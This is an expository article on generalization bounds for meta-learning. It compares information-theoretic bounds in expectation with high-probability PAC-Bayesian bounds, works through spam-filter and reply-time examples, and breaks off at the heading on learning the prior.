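# Information-Theoretic and PAC-Bayesian Generalization Bounds for Learning from Tasks

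## Learning from tasks and the two kinds of guarantee

Meta-learning, or learning to learn, is the part of machine learning in which an algorithm trains on many related problems so that it can learn a new one from very little data. It produces something that makes later training easier, such as good starting weights for a neural network or a data representation that suits many problems, rather than a model for a single problem. Because meta-learning is meant to help with new problems, theorists need to know how well a low error on the problems already studied predicts a low error on new ones. They address this with generalization bounds, which are inequalities that cap the difference between the error on the training data and the expected error on fresh data.

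The formal setting comes from *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2000), which proves bounds by measuring how rich a family of models the learner can choose from. Two later families of bounds depend instead on what the learner does with its data. PAC-Bayesian bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") measure how far the data move the learner from a starting point fixed in advance. Pentina and Lampert applied them to meta-learning in 2014, and most recent work has followed their approach, according to *More Flexible PAC-Bayesian Meta-Learning by Learning Learning Algorithms* (Zakerinia, Behjati and Lampert, 2024). Information-theoretic bounds measure how much the learner's output reveals about its data. The first for meta-learning appeared in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Meta-Learning and Applications* (Jose and Simeone, 2021).

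### One filter per user

Suppose a mail provider wants to fit a spam filter to each of its 500 users, who differ in what they consider junk. Each user has marked only 20 messages, which is far too few to train a filter from scratch. The provider could instead pool all 10,000 messages and train one filter for everybody. Chen, Jose and colleagues (2022), in *Learning with Limited Samples*, call this joint learning. They point out that it helps only if a single set of parameters works well for everyone, and that it does not prepare the shared model to adapt to a new user.

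Meta-learning keeps the users' data apart and trains a separate filter for each. The users share only the way of training. Jose and Simeone give a simple example, biased regularization. For each user the provider picks the filter weights $w$ that minimize

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\ell(w,Z_j)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w-u\rVert^2 ,$$

where $Z_1,\dots,Z_m$ are the user's marked messages, $\ell$ is the loss (a score for how badly the filter handles a message) and $u$ is a vector common to all users. A large $\lambda$ holds every filter close to $u$, and a small one lets each user's own messages decide. The provider uses the 500 users to find a good $u$. When user 501 arrives and marks 20 messages, it runs the same minimization with that $u$.

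Each user's problem is a *task*, and there are $n=500$ training tasks with $m=20$ samples each. The *base learner* fits one user's filter, and the *meta-learner* extracts $u$ from all the training tasks. The meta-learner's output is the *meta-parameter*, written $U$ from here on because it depends on random data. Other methods use other meta-parameters. In model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), probably the best-known method, $U$ is an initialization from which the base learner takes one or a few gradient steps. In most PAC-Bayesian work it is a *prior*, a probability distribution over models that favours some of them before the new task's data are available. Zakerinia and colleagues let the meta-learner choose among whole learning algorithms.

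### The environment and the gap

Data from old users are informative about new ones because the tasks of both come from the same *task environment*, an unknown probability distribution $\mathcal{T}$ over tasks. Each task is a distribution $\mu$ over samples, which here are messages labeled with the user's verdicts. One draws $n$ tasks $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_n$ independently from $\mathcal{T}$ and then $m$ independent samples from each, which gives the data sets $S_1,\dots,S_n$, written $S_{1:n}$. The theory needs no other notion of "related" tasks. An environment of face-recognition problems, for example, puts its weight on such problems. Baxter describes an experiment in which he and Bartlett learned a measure of distance between images from a subset of 400 Japanese characters and then used it, unchanged, to learn 2,600 unseen characters.

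The *meta-training loss* is the average loss on the samples of the observed tasks, after the base learner has trained on each:

$$\hat R(U)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}_{W_i\sim P(W\mid S_i,U)}\Big[\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\ell(W_i,Z_{ij})\Big].$$

Here $W_i$ is the model for task $i$ and $Z_{ij}$ the $j$-th sample in $S_i$. The notation $P(W\mid S_i,U)$ treats the base learner as a random procedure that takes in data and a meta-parameter and returns a model. The *new-task risk* is the expected loss on a fresh task after the base learner has trained on that task's own $m$ samples:

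$$R(U)=\mathbb{E}_{\mu\sim\mathcal{T}}\;\mathbb{E}_{S\sim\mu^m}\;\mathbb{E}_{W\sim P(W\mid S,U)}\;\mathbb{E}_{Z\sim\mu}\big[\ell(W,Z)\big].$$

The provider can compute $\hat R(U)$ but not $R(U)$, because it knows neither $\mathcal{T}$ nor any $\mu$. The *meta-generalization gap* is $R(U)-\hat R(U)$, and every bound in both families bounds this gap or its average.

Baxter defines risk differently from later work, which matters when comparing their results. His meta-learner outputs a set of models, and he scores the set by the *best* model in it for each new task. A separate theorem covers whether a base learner with 20 samples would find that model. The later definition combines the best model's error and the extra error from failing to find it in one number.

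### Two ways to be wrong

The provider can go wrong because it has met only 500 users, and it can go wrong because it has seen only 20 messages from each. To separate these errors, Jose and Simeone insert an intermediate quantity $\bar R(U)$, the loss of the base learner on its own training samples, averaged over fresh tasks from the environment. Then

$$R(U)-\hat R(U)=\underbrace{R(U)-\bar R(U)}_{\text{task-level error}}+\underbrace{\bar R(U)-\hat R(U)}_{\text{environment-level error}} .$$

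The task-level difference compares fresh samples with training samples within a new task, while the environment-level difference compares fresh tasks with the $n$ tasks the meta-learner has used.

A toy calculation shows how independent the two can be. Suppose the provider only wants to predict how long a user takes to answer a message, with squared error as the loss. Each user has a mean reply time, which varies across users with variance 1, and each user's individual reply times vary around that mean with variance 1.

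- Let the base learner predict the average of the user's own 20 reply times and ignore $U$. Its expected training loss is $1-\tfrac1{20}=0.95$ and its new-task risk is $1+\tfrac1{20}=1.05$. The gap of 0.10 is all task-level error, and a million more users would not reduce it.
- Let the base learner ignore the user and predict $U$, the average over all 10,000 reply times. The expected gap is now $2\,(\tfrac1{500}+\tfrac1{10000})=0.0042$, all of it environment-level error. Endless data from the same 500 users would only bring it down to 0.004.

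The pooled predictor has a much smaller gap but a much larger risk, about 2.00 against 1.05. A small gap means that the training loss is an accurate estimate of the risk, but both can still be high.

Environment-level error can also be large. The monograph by Chen and colleagues describes a task in which a model must tell from a picture how far an object has been rotated from its standard pose. With only a few similar objects to train on, the meta-learner may find a single model that gives the right angle for all of them without adaptation. Such a model fails on a sufficiently different object. This is *meta-overfitting*, overfitting to tasks instead of samples.

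### One data set per task, or two

In the formula for $\hat R(U)$, the base learner trains on $S_i$ and the meta-learner scores the result on the same $S_i$. This is *joint training*, and Reptile, a simpler relative of MAML, works this way. The score is too optimistic, for the same reason that 0.95 was below 1.05. MAML and most methods for learning from a handful of examples split each $S_i$ into a training part (the support set) of $m_{\mathrm{tr}}$ samples for the base learner and a validation part (the query set) of $m_{\mathrm{va}}=m-m_{\mathrm{tr}}$ samples for the score. Because the base learner never sees the validation part, the validation loss is an unbiased estimate of the loss on fresh samples from that task. Jose and Simeone show that the task-level term then drops out of the average gap, provided the base learner also trains on $m_{\mathrm{tr}}$ samples in the new task.

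The proviso has a drawback. If the 20 reply times are split into 15 for training and 5 for validation, the expected validation loss of the user-average predictor is $1+\tfrac1{15}\approx1.067$. This is the correct expected loss for a new user with 15 samples, but slightly too high for one with 20. A larger validation set gives a less variable score but leaves the base learner less data to train on. *Generalization Bounds For Meta-Learning* (Chen, Shui and Marchand, 2021) finds this trade-off in its own bound for split data. Splitting is not always better than joint training. The paper cites work by Bai and colleagues on a linear model, where joint training has the better constant in its rate, assuming that the model class contains the true model.

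### What is random

Both kinds of guarantee are statements about chance, and it helps to list where chance comes in:

- the training tasks (which 500 users happened to sign up);
- the samples in them (which 20 messages each user marked);
- the learner's own randomness, such as random initial weights, the order in which training visits the data, or noise that the designer adds on purpose, both in the meta-learner and in the base learner;
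- the new task (who user 501 turns out to be);
- the new task's samples, both the 20 messages that the newcomer marks and the later mail on which the filter has to perform.

$R(U)$ is defined as an average over the new task, its samples and the base learner's randomness, so neither kind of guarantee, in its standard form, bounds the risk for a particular new task, such as user 501's. The training data $S_{1:n}$ and the meta-learner's draw of $U$ are still random. Both kinds of guarantee usually average over $U$ too, but they treat $S_{1:n}$ differently.

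### Two kinds of guarantee

A *bound in expectation* has the form

$$\Big|\,\mathbb{E}_{S_{1:n}}\,\mathbb{E}_{U\mid S_{1:n}}\big[R(U)-\hat R(U)\big]\Big|\;\le\;B_{\mathrm{avg}} .$$

A *high-probability bound* has the form

$$\Pr_{S_{1:n}}\Big[\;\mathbb{E}_{U\mid S_{1:n}}[R(U)]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{U\mid S_{1:n}}[\hat R(U)]+B(S_{1:n},\delta)\;\Big]\;\ge\;1-\delta .$$

The first kind of guarantee bounds the generalization gap averaged over training sets, and $B_{\mathrm{avg}}$ is a single number for a given environment and algorithm. *A Unified Information-Theoretic Framework for Meta-Learning Generalization* (Wen, Gong and colleagues, 2025) includes this average in its definition of the gap. The second kind applies to the training set that was drawn, so the bound $B(S_{1:n},\delta)$ may depend on that set. The bound can fail with probability at most $\delta$, which the user chooses beforehand.

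Suppose a thousand providers each have their own 500 users from the same population, and all run the same algorithm. If $B_{\mathrm{avg}}=0.05$, the gap averaged over very many such providers is at most 0.05. Even so, 100 of the thousand could have a gap of 0.5 while the other 900 have none. Since gaps can also be negative, half the providers could even have a gap of $+0.5$ and half $-0.5$, which average to zero. A high-probability bound with $\delta=0.01$ gives each provider its own figure, and on average at most 10 of the thousand figures are wrong. Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, describes the result as a numerical certificate, for example that the risk is at most 0.12 with probability at least 0.99. No provider can tell whether its own certificate is wrong, and the inequality does not limit how far off a wrong certificate can be.

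Information-theoretic bounds for meta-learning are typically of the first kind and PAC-Bayesian bounds of the second, because their proofs take the average in different places.

### Measuring dependence on the data

If the provider had fixed $U$ before looking at any mail, the environment-level error would average to zero. When the meta-learner instead picks $U$ because it does well on these 500 users, the average may not be zero. Both families therefore include in $B$ a measure of how strongly the output depends on the data.

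The basic measure is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* of a distribution $P$ from a distribution $Q$,

$$D(P\Vert Q)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\Big[\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\Big],$$

with natural logarithms and with densities in place of probabilities for continuous quantities. It is zero when the two distributions coincide and positive otherwise. It is infinite if $P$ gives weight to something that $Q$ rules out, and swapping $P$ and $Q$ generally changes its value. For two normal distributions with the same variance $s^2$ and with means $a$ and $b$ it equals $(a-b)^2/(2s^2)$, so moving a standard normal distribution from mean 0 to mean 1 costs $\tfrac12$. Independent coordinates add up: the same move in each of a thousand network weights costs 500. In PAC-Bayesian bounds $Q$ is a distribution fixed before the data and $P$ the one chosen after seeing them.

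*Mutual information* applies the same measure to two random quantities. It is the divergence of their joint distribution from what that distribution would be if they were independent:

$$I(U;S_{1:n})=D\big(P_{U,S_{1:n}}\,\Vert\,P_U\,P_{S_{1:n}}\big).$$

The mutual information between $U$ and the data is zero for a meta-learner that ignores its data. It is at most $\log 8\approx2.08$ for one that chooses among eight candidate vectors, however many users it learns from. It is typically infinite for a meta-learner that computes a continuous $U$ deterministically from the data, which is one reason this literature so often studies learners that add noise.

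The last ingredient is a limit on how wildly the loss can fluctuate. A random quantity $X$ is *$\sigma$-sub-Gaussian* if

$$\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda(X-\mathbb{E}X)}\big]\le\frac{\lambda^2\sigma^2}{2}\quad\text{for every real }\lambda ,$$

which says that large deviations from the mean are no likelier than the exponential moments of a normal variable with standard deviation $\sigma$ would allow. Anything confined to an interval $[a,b]$ satisfies this with $\sigma=(b-a)/2$, by a classical result of Hoeffding, so a loss between 0 and 1 has $\sigma=\tfrac12$. Averaging $k$ independent copies divides $\sigma$ by $\sqrt{k}$. For a filter fixed in advance, the average loss over 20 messages from one user is thus sub-Gaussian with $\sigma=0.5/\sqrt{20}\approx0.11$.

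The same step works at the task level. The base learner's average loss on one user's messages is also between 0 and 1, so for a $U$ fixed in advance, its average over 500 users has $\sigma=0.5/\sqrt{500}\approx0.022$. For unbounded losses, Jose and Simeone have to assume separately that the per-task loss is sub-Gaussian, because a sub-Gaussian loss on single samples does not guarantee this when the tasks are also random.

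## The case for information-theoretic bounds

Bounds like Baxter's, which depend on how rich a family of models is, give the same value for any two learners that pick from that family, even if one returns nearly the same spam filter whatever mail it sees and the other fits every quirk of its 20 messages. Information-theoretic bounds are meant to give a value for one learner on one distribution. Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2024) argue in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* that guarantees specific to both the algorithm and the data give stronger results in situations where class-wide ones fail. Xu and Raginsky (2017) make the same case in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, pointing out that mutual information depends on the data distribution, the family of models and the learning algorithm, while the VC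 dimension, the classical measure of a family's richness, depends only on the family.

### A single task

The bound of Xu and Raginsky concerns ordinary learning, with one task $\mu$, a data set $S$ of $m$ samples and a learner that returns a model $W$. Write $L_\mu(w)$ for the expected loss of a model on a fresh sample and $L_S(w)$ for its average loss on the training samples. If the loss of every fixed model is $\sigma$-sub-Gaussian, then

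$$\Big|\,\mathbb{E}\big[L_\mu(W)-L_S(W)\big]\Big|\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{m}\,I(W;S)} .$$

The proof compares the real learner with an imaginary one whose model comes from a separate data set. The imaginary learner has an average gap of zero, and $I(W;S)$ limits how far the real learner's average gap can be from zero.

A learner trains a filter on $m=20$ messages with a loss between 0 and 1, so $\sigma=\tfrac12$. If it returns the same filter regardless of the data, then $I(W;S)=0$, and both the bound and the average generalization gap are zero.

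At the other extreme, a learner stores its 20 messages with the user's verdicts and lets all other mail through. Its output reveals the whole data set, so $I(W;S)$ equals the entropy of $S$ (the average amount of information in the data), which is 20 times the entropy $H(Z)$ of one message. Dividing by $m = 20$ leaves a bound of $\sqrt{H(Z)/2}$, which stays the same however many messages the user marks. This exceeds 1 even if only eight different messages are possible, all equally likely. Real mail varies far more, so the bound is vacuous, as it should be for a filter that handles stored mail perfectly but is useless on the rest.

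Now suppose the learner chooses whichever of eight ready-made filters makes the fewest mistakes on the 20 messages. The information is at most $\log 8\approx2.08$, which gives a bound of 0.23 for any user. If one user's junk is so easy to recognize that the same filter wins on 99% of the samples this user might have marked, and the other seven are equally likely to win on the rest, the information drops to about 0.08 and the bound to 0.04. A bound for the whole family of eight filters would be the same for every user.

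The second attraction is that nobody has to choose a prior. For any distribution $Q$ over models, Xu and Raginsky use the identity

$$\mathbb{E}_S\,D\big(P_{W\mid S}\Vert Q\big)=I(W;S)+D\big(P_W\Vert Q\big),$$

where $P_W$ is the distribution of the learner's output averaged over training sets. The left side is the average price that a PAC-Bayesian bound charges for moving from $Q$ to the learner's actual choice. Mutual information is the lowest value this price can take, and it takes that value when $Q=P_W$. So an information-theoretic bound has the best possible prior built in.

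However, $P_W$ depends on the unknown $\mu$, so the bound does too. Because of this, when Xu and Raginsky look for the algorithm that best balances training loss against information, they have to replace $I(W;S)$ with the left side of the identity, which requires the designer to choose a prior $Q$. The result is the Gibbs algorithm, which draws models with a probability that falls exponentially in their training loss.

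### From samples to tasks

Jose and Simeone apply the single-task bound twice, once to tasks and once to samples. For split data, where the task-level term drops out, their bound is

$$\Big|\,\mathbb{E}\big[R(U)-\hat R(U)\big]\Big|\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}\,I(U;S_{1:n})} .$$

This is the single-task inequality with whole tasks in place of samples. Here $\hat R(U)$ is the average validation loss, and $\sigma$ refers to one task's average loss. The information term measures how much the meta-parameter reveals about the 500 users' mail. If the provider selects $U$ from eight candidate vectors, the bound is at most 0.046.

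With joint training, a task-level term appears as well:

$$\Big|\,\mathbb{E}\big[R(U)-\hat R(U)\big]\Big|\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}\,I(U;S_{1:n})}\;+\;\mathbb{E}_{\mu\sim\mathcal{T}}\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma_\mu^2}{m}\,I_\mu(W;S)} .$$

For a new task $\mu$, the quantity $I_\mu(W;S)$ measures how much the fitted model $W$ reveals about the task's $m$ samples $S$ when the base learner uses the $U$ that the meta-learner found. The parameter $\sigma_\mu$ limits how much the loss fluctuates within that task.

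An example with reply times shows how a shared $U$ affects this term. Suppose a base learner predicts $\alpha$ times the average of a user's 20 reply times plus $(1-\alpha)U$, and adds normal noise with variance 0.01. If the reply times are independent and normal with variance 1, and $U$ is fixed, the prediction carries $\tfrac12\log(1+5\alpha^2)$ nats of information about them. This is 0.90 for a base learner that uses only the user's data ($\alpha=1$) and 0.09 for one that relies mostly on $U$ ($\alpha=0.2$). Relying on other users' data through $U$ leaves less room to overfit to this user's data.

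As Jose and Simeone point out, the bounds concern only the gap, not the risk, so they don't show whether a meta-learner with a small $I(U;S_{1:n})$ has learned too little.

For split data, Chen and colleagues in their 2021 paper follow a different route. They bound the whole gap at once, treat the training parts $S^{\mathrm{tr}}_{1:n}$ as known and count only what the learner's output reveals about the validation parts $S^{\mathrm{va}}_{1:n}$:

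$$\Big|\,\mathbb{E}\big[R(U)-\hat R(U)\big]\Big|\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{n\,m_{\mathrm{va}}}\;I\big(U,W_{1:n};S^{\mathrm{va}}_{1:n}\,\big|\,S^{\mathrm{tr}}_{1:n}\big)} .$$

The information splits into a part for the meta-learner, $I(U;S^{\mathrm{va}}_{1:n}\mid S^{\mathrm{tr}}_{1:n})$, and a sum over the base learners' models. The meta-learner's part is the average KL divergence between the distribution of $U$ given all the data and its distribution given the training parts alone. The size of the split therefore involves a trade-off. If the provider moves ten messages per user from training to validation, $m_{\mathrm{va}}$ in the denominator grows, but so does the divergence, because $U$ is harder to predict from the smaller training parts.

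Chen and colleagues also criticize the split-data bound of Jose and Simeone. Its proof assumes that a model $W$ does not depend on the validation data once the training part is known. They call this unrealistic because $W$ depends on $U$, which the meta-learner tuned on validation data. For a new task, however, $U$ was settled before any of that task's data existed, so the independence holds there. Chen and colleagues also object that the bound tends to zero as tasks accumulate even when each task has hardly any samples, although errors on such tasks can be large. This objection seems to confuse the gap with the risk. If the base learner does badly on the validation data of thousands of such tasks, it will do equally badly on the next one, so the gap is close to zero.

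### When the information is infinite

All these bounds are usually vacuous for deterministic learners on continuous data, because the mutual information is infinite. Steinke and Zakynthinou (2020), in *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information*, explain that even a single data point from a continuous distribution carries infinite information. A learner can reveal one sample out of a million without harming generalization, yet the mutual information is still infinite. Even the average of normally distributed numbers has infinite mutual information with those numbers.

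Jose and Simeone have a partial remedy, which extends earlier single-task work. They replace the information about the whole data set with an average over individual tasks,

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sqrt{2\sigma^2\,I(U;S_i)} ,$$

and show that this is never larger than their first bound. For a $U$ that averages the normal reply times of 500 users, $I(U;S_{1:n})$ is infinite, but the information about any one user is only 0.001, since each user contributes one five-hundredth of the variance of $U$.

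The remedy fails when the output can coincide exactly with part of the data. Suppose a filter gives each message a junk score and blocks everything above a threshold, and the learner sets the threshold to one of the 20 scores it has seen. Each score then has some chance of being the threshold, which makes even $I(W;Z_j)$ infinite. The problem is not specific to this learner. Steinke and Zakynthinou cite a result of Bassily and colleagues on learners that return a threshold and make no mistakes on their training data. If there are infinitely many possible scores, the mutual information of such a learner has no finite bound that holds for all distributions. Yet thresholds are among the simplest families in classical theory, with a VC dimension of 1.

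Steinke and Zakynthinou change the question from how much of the data one could reconstruct from the output to how well one could recognize the data. Imagine that each of the $m$ training samples has a twin from the same distribution, which the learner never sees, and that a fair coin decides which of the two goes into the training set. Show an observer all $2m$ samples, which form the doubled data set $\tilde Z$, and the learner's output. The conditional mutual information, or CMI, is the information that the output then gives about the coin flips $B=(B_1,\dots,B_m)$. The twins exist only in the analysis, so nobody has to collect them. For a loss between 0 and 1,

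$$\Big|\,\mathbb{E}\big[L_\mu(W)-L_S(W)\big]\Big|\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{2}{m}\,I(W;B\mid\tilde Z)} .$$

Each of the $m$ coin flips holds one bit, or $\log2\approx0.69$ in natural units, so the CMI cannot exceed $m\log2$. A constant learner has a CMI of zero. A learner that reveals all its data reaches the maximum, where the generalization bound is 1.18 and thus vacuous. The threshold learner's CMI is now finite too. Given the 40 known scores, its output is one of 40 values, so its CMI is at most $\log40\approx3.69$. The generalization bound is a weak 0.61 for 20 messages but falls to 0.09 for 2,000.

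For losses between 0 and 1, the change raises the factor in front of the information from $2\sigma^2=\tfrac12$ in the bound of Xu and Raginsky to 2. The CMI never exceeds the mutual information, but the new bound is smaller only when the CMI is less than a quarter of the mutual information. For the learner with eight ready-made filters, the old bound may well be better.

### Doubling tasks and samples

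*Conditional Mutual Information-Based Generalization Bound for Meta Learning* (Rezazadeh, Jose and colleagues, 2020) extends the idea to meta-learning, where both tasks and samples need twins. For $n=2$ training tasks with $m=3$ samples each, the construction is as follows.

1. Draw four tasks from the environment, and pair task 1 with task 3 and task 2 with task 4.
2. Draw six samples from each task, and pair sample 1 with 4, 2 with 5 and 3 with 6. This gives a doubled data set $\tilde Z$ of 24 samples.
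3. Flip one coin per pair of tasks. Suppose the coins $A=(0,1)$ select task 1 from the first pair and task 4 from the second.
4. For each selected task, flip three more coins, one per pair of samples. If $B_1=(0,1,1)$, task 1 contributes samples 1, 5 and 6. If $B_2=(1,0,1)$, task 4 contributes samples 4, 2 and 6.

The meta-learner then trains on six of the 24 samples:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
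|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | train | – | – | – | train | train |
| Task 2 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Task 3 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Task 4 | – | train | – | train | – | train |

The other 18 samples serve as the test. The six unused ones in tasks 1 and 4 stand for fresh data from familiar tasks, and the twelve in tasks 2 and 3 stand for new tasks. Eight coins decide everything, so there are 256 equally likely training sets. (Wen and colleagues reuse one set of sample coins for all tasks, which brings the number down to five.)

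For a loss between 0 and 1, the bound of Rezazadeh and colleagues reads

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(U)-\hat R(U)\big]\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\,I\big(U;A,B_{1:n}\mid\tilde Z\big)}\;+\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sqrt{\frac{2}{m}\,I\big(W;B_i\mid\tilde Z,A_i\big)} .$$

The environment-level term measures how much an observer with all 24 samples could infer about the eight coins from $U$. The task-level term measures how well the observer could tell, from a base learner's model, which half of one task's samples the learner trained on. If there is only one task and $U$ is fixed, the environment-level term vanishes and the bound reduces to the single-task CMI bound.

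Rezazadeh and colleagues consider it an advantage that this bound is always finite. The advantage is modest because their worst-case value is $\sqrt{2\log2}\,(\sqrt{1+m}+1)$, which is 3.5 for three samples per task and 6.6 for twenty. This value grows with $m$ because the environment-level term includes the coins for samples but is divided only by the number of tasks.

Common learners reach this ceiling in the environment-level term. Let $U$ be the average of the six training samples. With continuous data, the 256 possible training sets have 256 different averages, so $U$ reveals every coin flip. The term is therefore 2.4, even though averaging is a very stable procedure. CMI is useful for learners whose output singles out a few data points, like the threshold learner, and for those with few possible outputs, but it helps little with a deterministic learner that blends all its data into one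 continuous number. Later bounds therefore use the information in the losses instead of the parameters.

### What noise does to training

Another way to limit the information is to blur the output, and here the theory has the most to say about actual algorithms. Consider a meta-learner that improves $U$ by gradient steps, as MAML does, and adds random noise to each:

$$U^{t}=U^{t-1}-\beta_t\,G_t+\xi_t .$$

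Here $G_t$ is the gradient of the validation loss on the tasks chosen at step $t$, $\beta_t$ is the step size, and $\xi_t$ is normal noise with variance $\gamma_t^2$ in each of the $d$ coordinates. If no gradient is longer than $L$, Jose and Simeone obtain, for split data,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(U)-\hat R(U)\big]\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}\sum_{t}\frac d2\log\Big(1+\frac{\beta_t^2L^2}{d\,\gamma_t^2}\Big)} .$$

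Each summand bounds the information that one step can reveal. Given $U^{t-1}$, the step is a move of length at most $\beta_tL$ plus noise, and the logarithm is the standard formula for how much information can pass through such a channel. The final $U$ can reveal no more than all the steps combined.

If the longest possible step, $\beta_tL$, is as large as the noise level $\gamma_t$, each step reveals at most half a nat of information, so 200 steps reveal at most 100 nats, and with 500 tasks the bound is 0.32. Doubling the noise level cuts the information to a quarter and the bound to 0.16. Longer training and larger steps raise the bound, and more noise lowers it. The dimension $d$ by itself hardly raises the bound, contrary to what one would expect from counting parameters. Jose and Simeone tested the bound on a small logistic regression problem and found it loose but correct about how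 the gap depends on the ratio of noise to step size.

The weakness is $L$, the cap on the gradient's length. In that logistic regression problem it is $2\sqrt d\,e^{\sqrt d}$, which is about 20 for three inputs and about 440,000 for a hundred. Chen and colleagues avoid this worst-case value. In their noisy version of MAML, each step adds an amount proportional to $\eta_t\lambda_t\lVert\epsilon_t\rVert^2$, where $\eta_t$ is the learning rate and a larger $\lambda_t$ means less noise. The vector $\epsilon_t$ is the *gradient incoherence*, the difference between the gradient on all the data chosen for that step, both training and validation, and the gradient on the training part alone. A large gradient therefore adds nothing if the training part gives the same gradient.

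Unlike a parameter count, this shows practitioners that overfitting comes from the training steps where the two parts of the data give different updates. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues cite the same quantity in single-task learning as an example of what researchers have learned about noisy training from the framework.

Strictly speaking, the lesson applies to a modified version of MAML that adds noise. MAML itself adds none, and the bound of Jose and Simeone is infinite when $\gamma_t=0$. But the noise can be very small. On Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters, Chen and colleagues found that their noisy version and their own run of MAML both reached a best accuracy of about 97% on new tasks. The explanation therefore plausibly carries over to MAML, though no theorem here proves it.

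### Bounds made for one problem

Jose and Simeone concede that their bounds are generally no tighter than guarantees made for one specific problem, such as ridge regression with a learned bias vector. In one of their examples, the tasks are coins with different biases, and the base learner estimates a coin's bias from a few flips and the shared $U$. They can calculate the exact gap here, and it is inversely proportional to $n$ and contains the variance of the biases across tasks, which measures how similar the tasks are. The information-theoretic bound depends on task similarity only indirectly, through $I(U;S_{1:n})$ and $\sigma$, and Jose and Simeone leave a bound with an explicit measure of similarity to future work.

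They answer that the bounds serve another purpose. The bounds hold for any base learner and any meta-learner, including ones for which nobody can do the special calculation, and they indicate how many tasks and samples are needed before the training loss can be trusted. Rezazadeh and colleagues add that much of the specialized work bounds a different quantity, how far the learned $U$ falls short of the best possible $U$, so the figures are not directly comparable.

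Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues go further and question whether bounds should aim to be tight. Someone who only wants an unbiased estimate of the risk can test the model on a single fresh sample. Bounds in expectation are meant to explain why the training loss and the risk differ. This is a fair reply to the criticism that the bounds are loose, as long as they track the gap between the two when the algorithm or the data change. The noisy-training results meet this condition at least in part.

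The case for these bounds is less convincing where they fail altogether. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues construct a problem where uniform stability, a classical limit on how much replacing one training sample can change the loss, shows that the learner generalizes, but most existing bounds of this kind cannot. They also point out that KL divergence ignores the distance between models, so it is infinite if the learner can return a model that the reference distribution rules out, however close that model is to permitted ones and however rarely the learner returns it. For such cases they develop more mathematically involved bounds based on the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other.

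## The case for PAC-Bayesian bounds

A mail provider with 500 particular users wants a guarantee for the filters it has trained, computed from its own data, rather than an average over all the users it might have had. It also wants to keep tuning, for example by changing the regularizer or training for longer, and to use whatever works best. PAC-Bayesian bounds meet these needs. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the training set, they hold for the set the provider drew, and they contain only quantities it can compute. They also hold simultaneously for every output the learner could choose, so the provider can train its learner by minimizing the bound itself.

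### A single task

Take one task $\mu$ and fix a prior $P$ over models before seeing any data. For any other distribution $Q$ over models, let $L_\mu(Q)$ and $L_S(Q)$ be the expected loss and the training loss of a model drawn from $Q$, averaged over the draw. If the loss lies between 0 and 1 and $S$ holds at least eight samples, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of $S$,

$$L_\mu(Q)\;\le\;L_S(Q)+\sqrt{\frac{D(Q\Vert P)+\log(2\sqrt m/\delta)}{2m}}\qquad\text{for all } Q \text{ at once.}$$

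The distribution $Q$ that the learner chooses after seeing the data is called the *posterior*, though it need not come from Bayes' rule. *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem* (Maurer, 2013), which dates from 2004, proves a slightly stronger inequality that implies this one. It replaces the $m$ in earlier versions with $\sqrt m$. With 10,000 samples, the same bound then fails with probability 1/10,000 instead of 1/100. Other bounds contain an even smaller logarithm, but Alquier points out that bounds of this type have smaller constants and can be better when there are few samples.

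Suppose the prior gives equal weight to each of the eight ready-made filters, and the learner picks the one that does best on 20 messages. The posterior puts all its weight on that filter, so $D(Q\Vert P)=\log 8\approx2.08$. With $\delta=0.05$, the bound on the gap is 0.43, compared with 0.23 for the bound in expectation. The difference comes from the term $\log(2\sqrt m/\delta)\approx5.19$, which is needed because the PAC-Bayesian bound applies to one particular set of 20 messages.

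The words "for all $Q$ at once" matter because learners search among many predictors. Suppose a learner has 1,000 worthless filters, each of which guesses at random. On 20 messages, one of them will probably get at least 17 right, which is a training error of 15% against a true error of 50%. For a single filter picked beforehand, a gap above 0.27 has a probability of at most 5%, but the search has produced a gap of 0.35. Maurer's theorem accounts for this search through the divergence. With equal prior weight on all 1,000 filters, the divergence for the selected filter is $\log 1000\approx6.9$, and the bound on the gap is 0.55. The provider can compare training methods, stop early or minimize the right-hand side, and the guarantee still covers the result.

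A small bound depends on a good prior. Suppose a filter has 50 weights, and both $P$ and $Q$ are normal distributions with variance 1 in each weight, with $Q$ centred at a good filter for the user. If each weight of that filter is 1 away from zero, a prior centred at zero gives a divergence of 25, and with 20 messages the bound is 0.87. If the prior's centre is within 0.2 of each weight, the divergence is at most 1 and the bound is at most 0.39. The ideal prior depends on the unknown $\mu$, but it can be roughly estimated from other users' data. This is still the standard argument for PAC-Bayesian meta-learning. *PAC-Bayesian Meta-Learning for Few-Shot Identification of Linear Dynamical Systems* (2026) uses it to justify a training objective that adds the divergence to the fit term.

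### Learning the prior

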